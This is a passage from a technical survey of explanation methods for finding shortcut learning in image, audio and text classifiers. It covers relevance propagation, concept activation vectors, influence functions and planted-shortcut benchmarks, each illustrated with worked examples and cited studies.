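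The marginal version can also show the effect of a missing tag. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give each feature's score as its weight times the difference between its value and its average. If the tag has a weight of 3 and half of the X-rays have one, a missing tag scores −1.5. If only 1% have one, it scores −0.03, which is easy to overlook.

### Relevance propagation

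Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and works backwards through the network. Each neuron passes its relevance, a share of the output, to the neurons in the layer below in proportion to what they contributed to it. In its basic form, the rule is

Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ) × Rₖ

where Rₖ is the relevance of neuron k and zⱼₖ is the contribution of neuron j to neuron k, for example its activation times the weight between them. When the process reaches the pixels, their relevance forms the heat map.

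If a single neuron computes the capped toy model, its output of 1 is divided between the disease and the tag in the ratio 0.2 to 3, which again gives scores of 0.0625 and 0.9375. A missing tag scores 0 because it contributes nothing to the output.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that the scores depend on a network's internal structure. Two networks that give the same output for every input can get different heat maps, so different maps don't prove that the models respond differently to a tag.

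The method nevertheless helped find a shortcut in a winning entry to the PASCAL VOC image recognition competition. Samek and Müller report that the entry recognised horses partly by a copyright mark. The organisers had collected the images automatically from the photo site Flickr, where many horse pictures had the mark, and neither they nor the participants noticed the problem for years. Samek and Müller say that explaining the prediction for a single test image can reveal such a problem in extreme cases, but the image would have to contain the mark.

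### Shortcuts in unsupervised models

An unsupervised model learns from data that has no labels for a particular task. Developers often use one as the encoder that produces the lists of numbers a small classifier takes as input. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used relevance propagation to look for shortcuts in such models before anyone had trained a classifier on their output.

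Since an unsupervised model may have no class prediction to explain, researchers have instead explained why it treats two images as similar. The model converts each image into a list of numbers, and two images count as similar if the dot product of their lists is large. BiLRP, an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), divides this similarity score among pairs of patches, one from each image, and draws lines between the pairs that contribute most. If the model relies on a printed label that appears in both images, the lines should connect the two labels.

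Another COVID-19 dataset, like the one DeGrave and colleagues built, combined images from separate sources. It had 2,597 negative X-rays from NIH and 535 X-rays from an online repository, of which 342 were positive. A classifier trained on the output of PubMedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images and their captions, had an accuracy of 88.6%, with the positive and negative classes weighted equally. It classified every NIH image correctly. On images from the repository, its accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly detected COVID-19 in 40% of the negative ones, or about ten of only 25 in the test set.

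BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP's similarity scores for pairs of positive X-rays came from text-like annotations on both images. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that this reliance on text made it hard to separate the repository's positive images from its negative ones. Unlike the comparison of accuracies, the BiLRP analysis did not require knowing each image's source.

Models trained on everyday photographs had similar problems. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, rated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn to recognise altered copies of the same picture, relied on the truck itself. On pictures of fish, all three models responded mainly to the people.

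Kauffmann and colleagues checked the result for trucks by adding the logo to every test image, so that it no longer helped distinguish between eight kinds of truck. For fish, they tested only on photographs with people in them and rebalanced the kinds of fish.

| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, only photographs with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
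| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised model | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The truck result is convincing because only the logo changed, and only CLIP lost much accuracy. Removing the internal features of CLIP that responded most to text raised its accuracy to 85.0% with the logo on every image. The fish result is weaker evidence. Even the supervised model lost two points, so photographs with people in them may just be harder to classify.

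Kauffmann and colleagues argue that these shortcuts come more from the training method than from the data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match random crops of the same picture, and a person in the centre is often enough to do this. CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions, and text and faces in the picture often help. If they are right, a classifier trained on a carefully balanced small labelled dataset can still inherit a preference for text from the pretrained model it is built on.

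### Removing patches and tokens

The simplest way to test whether a part of an image matters is to remove it and run the model again. The part's score is the drop in the output. For the toy model without a cap, removing the tag lowers the output by 3, and removing the disease lowers it by 0.2.

To remove part of an image, programs usually cover it with grey, black or a blur. The covered image may look unlike anything in the training data, so the covering itself may change the output. Researchers call this missingness bias. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, avoid covering the image by using vision transformers. These networks cut an image into patches, process each as a separate unit called a token, and can run with a token left out.

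The model in their formulas divides an image into 196 tokens. The influence of a token is the model's confidence in the correct class with all the tokens, minus its confidence without that one. Kang and colleagues then compare the tokens inside a box drawn around the object with those outside it, using two ratios:

average index = average influence outside the box / average influence inside

maximum index = largest influence outside the box / largest influence inside

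A value above 1 suggests that the model relies more on the surroundings than on the object. Suppose a bird fills 49 tokens with an average influence of 0.01 and a maximum of 0.05. A watermark fills one token outside the box, with an influence of 0.30, and the other 146 tokens have none. The average index is 0.2, but the maximum index is 6. The average index can miss a small mark, while the maximum index can miss many weak cues spread over a background.

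Kang and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet and found that networks with the same architecture relied on the surroundings to very different degrees, depending on how they had been trained. In some classes, several networks relied heavily on features outside the box for many images. Common causes included watermarks and background artefacts.

Location is only an approximate guide to whether a feature is spurious. A box around a gull also contains some water, and a scratch on the bird counts as part of the bird. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the indices can mislead when labels are inconsistent, the picture contains other objects, or the relevant area is very small.

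Removing one part at a time also misses cues that can replace each other. Suppose an X-ray has two tags that each add 3 to a model's output, which is capped at 1. Removing either tag leaves the output at 1, so both get a score of zero, although their Shapley values are 0.5 each. This could easily happen in practice, since many separate regions of the X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied were each enough to identify the hospital.

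### Cues without a place of their own

A heat map shows where the important pixels are, but not which of their properties matter. In the wolf and husky study, a high score on the ground could mean that the classifier responded to snow or just to something bright. The researchers' description, "snow (or light background at the bottom)", allows for both. A heat map of a wolf on snow can't distinguish between them, but testing the classifier on photographs of wolves on pale sand could help.

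A heat map can understate a cue that covers the whole image. Suppose the toy model's tag is replaced by a slight colour cast from the scanner. If the cast's score of 3 is spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each pixel gets about 0.00006. If the disease covers 500 pixels, its score of 0.2 comes to 0.0004 per pixel, nearly seven times as much. The heat map would highlight the disease, although the colour cast accounts for 94% of the output.

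LIME has the same problem. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if a model calls sepia-toned pictures "retro", no list of present and absent patches can explain why. A person would have to define a feature such as "sepia tone" and give LIME a way to remove it from the whole picture.

For some cues, researchers can divide the image by spatial frequency as well as by pixel. High frequencies are fine detail, such as sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, and low frequencies are smooth changes over larger areas. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a simple detector of manufacturing defects that compares each new picture with pictures of good products, and they split its scores in both ways.

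The pixel map mostly highlighted the actual defects, with some relevance scattered over the background. The frequency analysis traced much of this scattered relevance to fine detail. The researchers then switched to a method of shrinking the pictures that improved their quality but smoothed away some of that detail, and the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Frequency analysis can reveal a dependence on sharpness, but detecting a dependence on a colour cast would require a different set of features, which someone would have to think of testing.

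### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual explanation is a slightly changed version of the input that gets a different prediction. For a sick patient with a tag, removing the tag lowers the toy model's output from 3.2 to 0.2, so the model no longer predicts the disease. Removing the disease lowers the output only to 3, so the prediction stays the same. The smallest change that alters the prediction is therefore to remove the tag. For a sick patient without a tag, the counterfactual adds one. This reveals the shortcut, which Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline did not reveal on the same X-ray.

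The changed image has to look realistic. If a program can adjust pixels freely, it will often find tiny changes all over the image that alter the prediction but mean nothing to a person. Many methods therefore use a generative model G, a network that produces images from a short list of numbers z. One common approach searches for the z that minimises

loss(f(G(z)), desired prediction) + λ × distance(x, G(z))

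The loss is small when the new image gets the desired prediction, the distance is small when the new image resembles the original x, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. A developer compares the two images to see what changed. Unlike a heat map, the new image can show a change of colour or sharpness directly.

A small dataset makes this much harder, because the generator usually learns from the same images as the classifier. If nearly every tagged X-ray shows a sick patient, the generator may not learn to separate the tag from the disease. When it generates a healthy version, it may then remove both, and a doctor could reasonably conclude that the classifier had relied on the lungs. With very few images, the generator may be unable to draw a tag at all. It may also add flaws that the classifier might respond to.

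Editing one feature at a time can separate changes that the generator makes together. For example, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers in one test and moved the shoulders in another. Such edited images can also serve as extra training examples.

The direction of the change matters when any one of several cues is enough for a prediction. If an X-ray has two tags and either is enough for a diagnosis, a counterfactual that reverses the diagnosis must remove both. If the X-ray has no tags, adding one is enough to produce the diagnosis, so the counterfactual may never show the other.

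## Explaining a whole model: clusters, concepts, influential examples and readable models

A heat map explains only one prediction, so a developer who checks a few can miss a shortcut that affects many. If one X-ray in 100 has a hospital's tag, a developer who checks 50 randomly chosen heat maps has about a 60% chance of seeing none with the tag. Checking all of them takes too long for most datasets. PASCAL VOC, in which many horse pictures have a copyright mark, has 9,963 photographs, and checking them at 20 seconds each would take 55 hours. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) add in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that such a search depends on how observant the examiner is and how well they know the subject.

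With only 20 photographs, a developer can look at every heat map. But one odd heat map may be noise, so the developer still has to check whether the oddity recurs and whether the model depends on it.

### Clustering the heat maps

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heat maps automatically. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation to compute a heat map for every image of a class, then shrinks each map to the same small size, such as 20 by 20 values. It links each map to the few that most resemble it and looks for groups with many links within them and few between them.

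To count the groups, the program builds a matrix

L = D − W

where W has a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair, and D lists the number of links each heat map has. The number of eigenvalues of L that equal zero is the number of completely separate groups. Suppose three heat maps highlight a horse, three highlight the bottom left corner, and each links only to the other two in its group. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, so there are two groups. If one stray link joins the groups, the second eigenvalue rises to 0.44, but there is still a large jump before the third. This jump, the eigengap, indicates the number of clusters when real data are untidy. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of L, which allows comparisons between classes of different sizes.

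They applied the method to a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image classifier that summarises small local patterns. Its heat maps for horses fell into four clusters. One showed horses and riders, another showed hurdles and other riding equipment, and the other two showed the copyright mark, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the mark. Clustering the pictures themselves gave only one dense group, so the marked pictures stood out by how the classifier treated them, not by their general appearance.

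Editing the pictures confirmed that the classifier depended on the mark. When the researchers removed the mark from a horse picture, the classifier no longer classified it as a horse. When they added the mark to a picture of a sports car, it classified the car as a horse. Removing the mark from the horse picture hardly changed a deep neural network's prediction. Yet the two models had almost the same average precision for horses, a measure of how well they rank horse pictures above the others, at 80.5% and 81.6%.

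The horse result is weaker evidence for SpRAy than the aeroplane result, because the researchers already knew about the horse mark from inspecting heat maps by hand. The deep network needed square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the edges. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue sky. Clustering revealed that the network used this padding to recognise some aeroplanes, which manual inspection of heat maps for all 20 classes had missed. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

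Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the Fisher vector classifier's shortcuts partly to its fairly small and not very varied training set. The deep network had already learned from the much larger ImageNet, which has several classes of horses and cats. The explanation is plausible, but the two models also differ in design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

A person still has to decide what each cluster means, including the large ones. The Fisher vector classifier recognised nearly all boats by the water below them, and a shortcut this common may fill the main cluster. A colour cast over every image may not produce a distinct cluster, and a very small group can go unnoticed.

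Anders and colleagues extended SpRAy to datasets with hundreds of classes and millions of images. They point out that accidental shortcuts are harder to detect than backdoors, which an attacker plants by adding a mark to training images of other classes and changing their labels. A backdoor mark has to outweigh the real content of the picture, while an accidental mark usually appears together with real signs of the class and so influences the model less.

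### Testing a concept that somebody has named

A cluster shows where the model's evidence lies, but not whether the model responds to, for example, a zebra's stripes or its outline. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a test for this called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). TCAV uses a network's activations, the numbers that the neurons in one layer produce for an input.

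The user collects images that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two sets. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to the boundary between them, pointing towards the concept. For each image x of the class under study, the program calculates the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

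where f(x) stands for the activations and h for the rest of the network, which turns them into a score for the class. If S(x) is positive, a small step towards the concept raises that score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive. If this is true of 80 zebra pictures out of 100, the score for stripes is 0.8. A score near 0.5 suggests that the concept has no consistent effect.

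Any set of images, even a meaningless one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random images, typically 500 times, and use a statistical test to check that the average score differs from 0.5. Their results for widely used image networks included links between red and fire engines and between stripes and zebras.

The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S(x). The toy X-ray model is f = 0.2 × core + 3 × tag, so a step towards either the disease or the tag raises the output for every X-ray. Both concepts therefore get a score of 1, although the tag has 15 times the weight. Kim and colleagues note that one could use the size of S(x) instead.

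A confound in the concept images can also mislead the test. Suppose the model ignores the disease and computes 3 × tag. The user collects X-rays that show the disease, and 95% of them have a tag. In the random set, half of the X-rays have a tag and half show the disease. One simple way to compute v is to subtract the average of the random set from the average of the concept set, which gives 0.5 for the disease and 0.45 for the tag. A step in this direction increases both the disease and tag values, so the output rises and "disease" gets a score of 1.

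Kim and colleagues saw something similar when they sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector learned from photographs of "CEOs". The top three were pinstripes, perhaps because people in the photographs wore them.

TCAV cannot discover a shortcut on its own, because someone has to suspect the tag and collect pictures of it first. Anders and colleagues therefore do not use such tests to look for shortcuts. They use concept vectors afterwards, to check whether the network responds to something that clustering has already revealed.

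### How few examples make the vector noisy

Kim and colleagues used as few as 30 images for some concepts. A simple calculation shows how noisy the vector can then be. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons that vary independently, each with a variance of 1, and the concept shifts their average activations by a total distance of 3. If v is the difference between the averages of n concept images and N random images, its similarity to the true direction is about

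3 / √(9 + 1,000 × (1/n + 1/N))

where 1 means the same direction and 0 means an unrelated one.

| Concept images | Similarity to the true direction, with 1,000 random images |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.21 |
| 30 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 0.55 |
| 500 | 0.87 |

Even an unlimited number of random images would leave the similarity in the first row at 0.21, because nearly all the noise comes from the five concept images. Real neurons do not vary independently, so these figures only illustrate the problem.

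Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied the noise that comes from the random images. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images, and they found the same pattern in images, text, tables and combined data. Their analysis keeps the concept images fixed. This matches common practice, because random images are easy to get, while Broden, a popular source of labelled concepts, averages about 50 examples per concept.

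A steadier vector does not always give a steadier TCAV score. If S(x) is close to zero for many images, a tiny change in the vector can change the sign of S(x) for all of them. If this applies to 40% of a class, the score can vary by up to 0.4 between runs, however many random images each run uses. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a user might get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another and draw opposite conclusions. Averaging over s independent runs divides the variance of the score by s. *α-TCAV* (2026) also finds that the vectors become more stable as the sample grows, but the scores do not necessarily do so.

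Repeating the test with new random images does not reveal a problem with the concept images, which are the same in every run. If all 30 pictures of striped objects happen to have a white background, all 500 vectors will point partly towards white backgrounds, and the result may still be statistically significant. To detect this, the user would need a second, independently collected set of pictures of striped objects. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier work in which vectors for the same concept, learned from different datasets, were not very similar.

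### Searching for concepts nobody has named

*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that finds the directions in a model's activations that contribute most to its output, without any concept images. Principal component analysis, a standard method, instead finds the directions along which activations vary most, which may have little effect on the prediction. For a picture of a basketball game, the new method split one heat map into four, which highlighted the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball. A person can then look at each map and decide whether, for example, the outfits should count.

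BEE, a method presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, also supplies the names (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024, *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*). It uses an encoder such as CLIP, which turns both pictures and phrases into comparable lists of numbers, and adds a linear classifier with one list of weights for each class. These weights start as the encoder's numbers for the class name, such as "waterbird", and training then shifts them. If most of the waterbirds are on water, the weights for "waterbird" will move towards the numbers for "lake".

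To find candidate concepts, one program writes captions for the training images and another picks out phrases. A language model and a dictionary of word relations then remove any phrases related to the classes themselves, such as "pelican". This left 294 candidates for Waterbirds and 368,170 for ImageNet. For class k and concept c, the score is

score = wₖ · M(c) − min over k′ of wₖ′ · M(c)

where wₖ is the trained list of weights for the class and M(c) is the encoder's list for the phrase. If "lake" has a similarity of 0.30 to the waterbird weights and 0.10 to the landbird weights, it scores 0.20 for waterbirds. BEE keeps the concepts that come before the point where the sorted scores bend most sharply. This cut-off depends on the shape of the curve, so it does not establish how much a concept affects predictions.

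On Waterbirds, the concepts for landbirds included "forest", "bamboo" and "grass", and those for waterbirds included "lake", "boat" and "lifeguard". For ImageNet, Păduraru and colleagues tested three of the concepts with 1,000 artificial pictures per prompt, which they checked by hand.

| Animal | Added to the picture | Correct without it | Correct with it | Class suggested by the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
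| Peafowl | Firefighters | 100% | 5.3% | Fire truck, 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | Crossword, 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |

The firefighter result is the most convincing. Adding people might make the peafowl harder to recognise, but that would not explain why the classifier nearly always answered "fire truck". The shrimp result is less clear, because shrimp look somewhat like small lobsters. The size of the effect also depends on the pictures. On 20 pictures from a different image generator, each showing a peafowl and a firefighter, accuracy was 50%.

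Networks trained on ImageNet without CLIP made similar mistakes, which suggests that the association comes at least partly from ImageNet. But the effect varied greatly, even between two versions of ResNet-50 with different trained weights. One recognised 30.1% of the peafowl beside firefighters, and the other recognised 80.1%.

BEE also flagged the phrase "chest examination" in a classifier that sorts doctors' notes on chest X-rays by whether they report a problem. The phrase is unrelated to the patient's health, but the classifier did depend on it, though weakly. Adding it to every note lowered the classifier's recall, the share of notes with a problem that it recognised, by 2.2%.

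Because BEE uses the classifier's weights, it does not need examples that contradict the shortcut. Păduraru and colleagues tested this by removing the minority groups from the training data, then training classifiers with a penalty for treating the concepts BEE flagged as evidence for one class over another. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 57.9%, compared with 43.2% for ordinary training and 46.6% when they applied the penalty to random unrelated concepts. On CelebA, the penalty made almost no difference (10.4% compared with 9.6%).

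None of these tests used a very small dataset. A chance correlation would also shift the weights, so BEE could in principle identify one if the captions mention it. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that captions leave out many details and that the encoder may lose fine visual information. Automatic captions for X-rays, for example, are unlikely to mention the scanner's contrast setting, and BEE cannot identify a concept that is missing from its list.

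### Recurring sounds

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, combine explanations of single recordings with automatic descriptions. Their program divides a recording into segments of a tenth of a second, masks different combinations of segments, and estimates which ones most affect the classifier's output. It then silences everything except the top tenth. Six audio-language models then write captions for the remaining sound. Another language model condenses the captions from 30 recordings of a class into a few concepts, and the program keeps those that at least three of the six models agree on.

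To test this, Bolaños and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise five kinds of sound, on 400 clips of each. In each experiment, every training clip of one target sound also contained a second sound, such as laughter with applause. They counted the classifier as having learned a shortcut if it did significantly worse on clips without the second sound. Each score in the table is the average of the share of target clips the classifier recognised and the share of other clips it correctly classified as something else.

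| Target and second sound | Score with the second sound | Score without it | Concept related to the second sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | "Laughter" |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | "Continuous sound" |
| Car, male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | "Male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | "Speaking" |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | None |

The classifiers learned four of the five shortcuts, and the method clearly named three of them. A person would have to listen to the bird recordings to find out that "continuous sound" meant wind. One of the six captioning models identified the wind, but the other five did not, so the vote removed the right answer.

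Laughter did not appear among the concepts for a classifier trained on applause without laughter. This is weak evidence that the method avoids false alarms, because Bolaños and colleagues had deliberately chosen recordings without laughter. The dog and clock pair is a better check because the clock was present and the classifier had apparently not learned to use it, but it is only one case.

The method also produced some misleading concepts, including "explosion" and "beep" for the classifier trained on applause without laughter. Bolaños and colleagues explain that the captioning models mislabeled dense applause as an explosion, and that music can sound like a beep when the program cuts it into short pieces. They consider it a strength that the method found other background sounds, such as crowd noise. But a sound in an important segment may not be why the segment matters, so a developer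 would have to test each concept by adding or removing the sound.

### Tracing a prediction to its training examples

A model's mistake can also be explained by the training examples that led to it. The direct approach would be to remove one example, train the model again and see how its prediction changes, but this takes a separate training run for every example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the result without retraining. For a training example z and a test example t, removing z changes the loss on t by about

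change ≈ (1/n) · ∇ℓ(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

where n is the number of training examples. Each ∇ℓ is the gradient of an example's loss with respect to the model's adjustable numbers. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves. A positive result means that the prediction for t would get worse without z.

Suppose ten of 100 training X-rays have a tag. Nine of these ten show sick patients, labelled 1, and one shows a healthy patient, labelled 0. A simple model predicts w × tag, and its loss is half the squared error. Training sets w to 0.9, so a new healthy patient with a tag gets a prediction of 0.9 instead of 0. The table shows how removing a training X-ray would change the loss for this patient.

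| X-ray removed | Estimated change | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The healthy patient with a tag | +0.081 | +0.095 |
| One of the nine sick patients with a tag | −0.009 | −0.010 |
| One of the 90 patients without a tag | 0 | 0 |

In this ranking, a shortcut appears as a group of influential X-rays that share the tag, even if the lungs in them look nothing like the new patient's. The one counterexample has nine times the influence of any other X-ray.

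If the tenth tagged X-ray also showed a sick patient, w would be 1 and the model would fit all ten perfectly. Every training gradient would then be zero, and so would every influence. Removing any one of the ten would change nothing, because the other nine support the same rule. A ranking of single examples can therefore miss a shortcut that has no counterexamples, even though removing all ten X-rays together would eliminate it. Large networks that fit a small dataset almost perfectly come close to this situation.

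Koh and Liang tested their method on records of about 20,000 diabetic patients, using a logistic regression to predict who would return to hospital. The training data originally had 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. The researchers removed 20 who had not, so three of the remaining four had returned, and the model then predicted wrongly for many children in the test set. For one of these wrong predictions, the four children left in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patients. The model's weights were less revealing, because 14 of the 127 variables had a larger weight than the one for being a child.

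Influence functions work well for a model as simple as logistic regression but are less reliable for deep networks, whose training may not end at a single lowest point of the loss. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that the estimates were often poor for deeper networks and depended on details of training such as regularization. Even with an accurate ranking of training examples, a person still has to notice what the top ones have in common.

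### Models that can be read directly

Some models are simple enough for a person to read without a separate explanation method. A generalized additive model adds up the effects of the variables one by one:

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + …

Each f can be a curve of any shape, so a doctor can look at a graph of how risk changes with age, or read off the effect of asthma. Suppose the terms for a patient's other variables add up to −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. If the asthma term is −0.7, the total is −2.9 and the predicted risk falls to about 5%.

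Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained such a model, with added terms for some pairs of variables, on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, which combines hundreds of decision trees and is much harder to read. In the model, asthma lowered the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia.

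The correlation between asthma and survival was real. Patients with asthma who caught pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. More records from the same hospitals would have shown the same pattern, and a model that used it would have scored better on a random validation split. The model was right about who would die under existing care, but it was meant to help decide which patients could safely stay at home. If a hospital had sent asthma patients home because of their low risk scores, those patients would have lost the treatment that made their risk low.

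In an earlier project in the 1990s, a neural network was the most accurate model, but a system that learned readable rules from the same data produced the rule that asthma lowers risk. The researchers decided the network was too risky to use on patients, since it might have learned this pattern and others that nobody had noticed. In an additive model, a doctor can find the asthma term and correct it. Deleting asthma from the records before training would be less safe, because related variables such as wheezing could take over part of its effect.

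The asthma term was easy to question because it contradicted what doctors know, but a false pattern that fits their expectations would be harder to notice. The model also does not show why a term has its value, and in a small dataset the reason may be luck. If 20 patients with asthma each have a 10% risk of dying, there is a 12% chance that all of them survive, which would make asthma look protective even if they received no special treatment. A confidence interval can warn that a result may be due to chance, but recognising the effect of intensive care takes someone who knows how the hospital works.

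Additive models suit records whose variables have a clear meaning, but a single pixel doesn't have one. Concept bottleneck models address this by having a network first detect named concepts, such as webbed feet, and then predict the label from those alone. Păduraru and colleagues cite accuracy losses of up to 4.97% for one version. They also note that the network can learn shortcuts for detecting the concepts. For example, if nearly all the webbed feet in the training data are in pictures with water, the detector may respond to the water. It would then detect webbed feet on a sparrow by a lake, and the readable part of the model would still look sensible because the error is in the detector.

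## Whether explanations reveal a shortcut nobody suspected

A developer can use an explanation method to confirm a suspected shortcut or discover an unsuspected one, but confirming is easier. A developer who suspects that a model relies on a hospital's tag can pick X-rays that have the tag, check whether the heat maps highlight it, and remove it to see whether the predictions change. A developer without a suspicion does not know which X-rays to look at, which class to examine or which concept to test, and may not recognise the tag as a problem when a heat map highlights it.

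In some well-known successes, explanations mostly confirmed a shortcut that the researchers already knew about. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, deliberately trained their wolf and husky classifier to rely on snow. Explanations did reveal an unsuspected shortcut in a network that used sky-blue padding to help recognise aeroplanes. But researchers can't tell from such discoveries how often the methods fail, because undiscovered shortcuts go unreported. To measure failures, they plant a shortcut and test whether the explanations would reveal it to someone who didn't know about it.

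### Planted tags, stripes and blur

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues did this for three image tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five age groups, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and telling ten breeds of dog apart. The hand dataset had 12,282 training images and the knee dataset had 5,778. In each task, they added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class only. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

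They classed trained models with spurious scores above 0.85 as spurious and those with scores below 0.1 as normal. They then derived three measures by comparing explanations of the two kinds of model.

| Measure | Explanations compared | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Known feature | The spurious model's, for images with the feature, and an ideal one that highlights only the feature | High similarity |
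| Unknown feature | The spurious and normal models', for images without the feature | Low similarity |
| False alarm | The spurious and normal models', for images with the feature | Low similarity |

The unknown-feature measure covers the case where a developer does not know about the tag and looks only at ordinary X-rays. If the spurious model's explanations look just like a normal model's, nothing will alert the developer. A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the normal model's explanations with the ideal explanation. A high value means that a map highlights the tag even though the model does not rely on it.

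### Heat maps of models that ignore the tag

Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between heat maps with an index that equals 1 when they are identical. As a rule of thumb, they counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They tested plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Guided Backprop. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of 50 noisy copies of the image, and Guided Backprop passes only positive signals back through the network. The table shows the results for hand X-rays.

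| | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known feature | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown feature | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, normal model compared with ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known feature | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown feature | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

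The maps highlighted the tag fairly well when the model used it, but they largely missed the blur, even though the researchers knew where to look. No method scored above 0.35 for a known blur in any of the three tasks.

The maps also highlighted the tag for models that did not rely on it. With plain gradients, similarity to the ideal map was only slightly higher for the spurious models (0.65) than for the normal ones (0.56). For the dog photographs, it was lower for the spurious models (0.71) than for the normal ones (0.76). A developer who saw the tag highlighted on one of those maps would learn almost nothing about whether the model used it.

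False alarms matter most when real shortcuts are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that heat maps highlight the tag for 95% of the models that use it and 60% of those that do not. If one model in ten uses the tag, only about 15% of the models with a highlighted tag use it. To identify them, the developer has to remove the tag and run each model again.

Some of these apparent false alarms may be accurate. A model counts as normal if the tag rarely changes its predicted class, but the tag could still change its confidence, and a map that highlights the tag would then be correct. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a similar case. The researchers added coughs to the training recordings for a model that recognises emotions in speech, and the explanations located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92. For a model trained on the original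 recordings, one explanation focused on the word "great" but also gave some importance to a cough. The researchers think the cough did affect this model's scores, probably because its training data contained very few coughs.

### What weak similarity means

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heat maps do not reveal the tag or the stripes to a developer who doesn't know about them, but their scores do not clearly support this. Leaving out Guided Backprop, the unknown-feature scores for the tag were between 0.32 and 0.42 across the three tasks, which is weak or close to weak similarity on their own scale. The spurious models' maps of ordinary images therefore looked quite different from the normal models' maps, which is the better result by the measure's definition.

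Adebayo and colleagues do not report a baseline for how similar the maps of two normal models are. Those maps will also differ somewhat if the models are trained from different random starting points. If their similarity is also about 0.35, the planted tag made no visible difference, but if it is 0.8, the tag changed the maps a great deal. The researchers trained five models of each kind, so they could have made this comparison.

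Their practical conclusion is still plausible, for a different reason. A developer usually has one model and no clean version to compare it with, so they see only one set of maps and can't notice even a large difference between the two sets. A map of an X-ray without a tag also cannot highlight the tag. The scores therefore don't show that the shortcut is undetectable, but they don't give a developer a way to detect it.

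Guided Backprop fits the conclusion better, scoring 0.64 to 0.75 for an unknown tag. However, Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing a network's higher layers hardly affected the maps that methods of this type produced. Two models could therefore get similar maps even if they used different features.

### Concepts and influential images

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how a model responds to a concept that the user names. For the hand X-rays, a radiologist labelled images of six parts of the hand, such as the wrist and the finger joints. When the researchers also tested the tag or the stripes as concepts, TCAV distinguished the spurious models from the normal ones, but it did not when they tested the blur.

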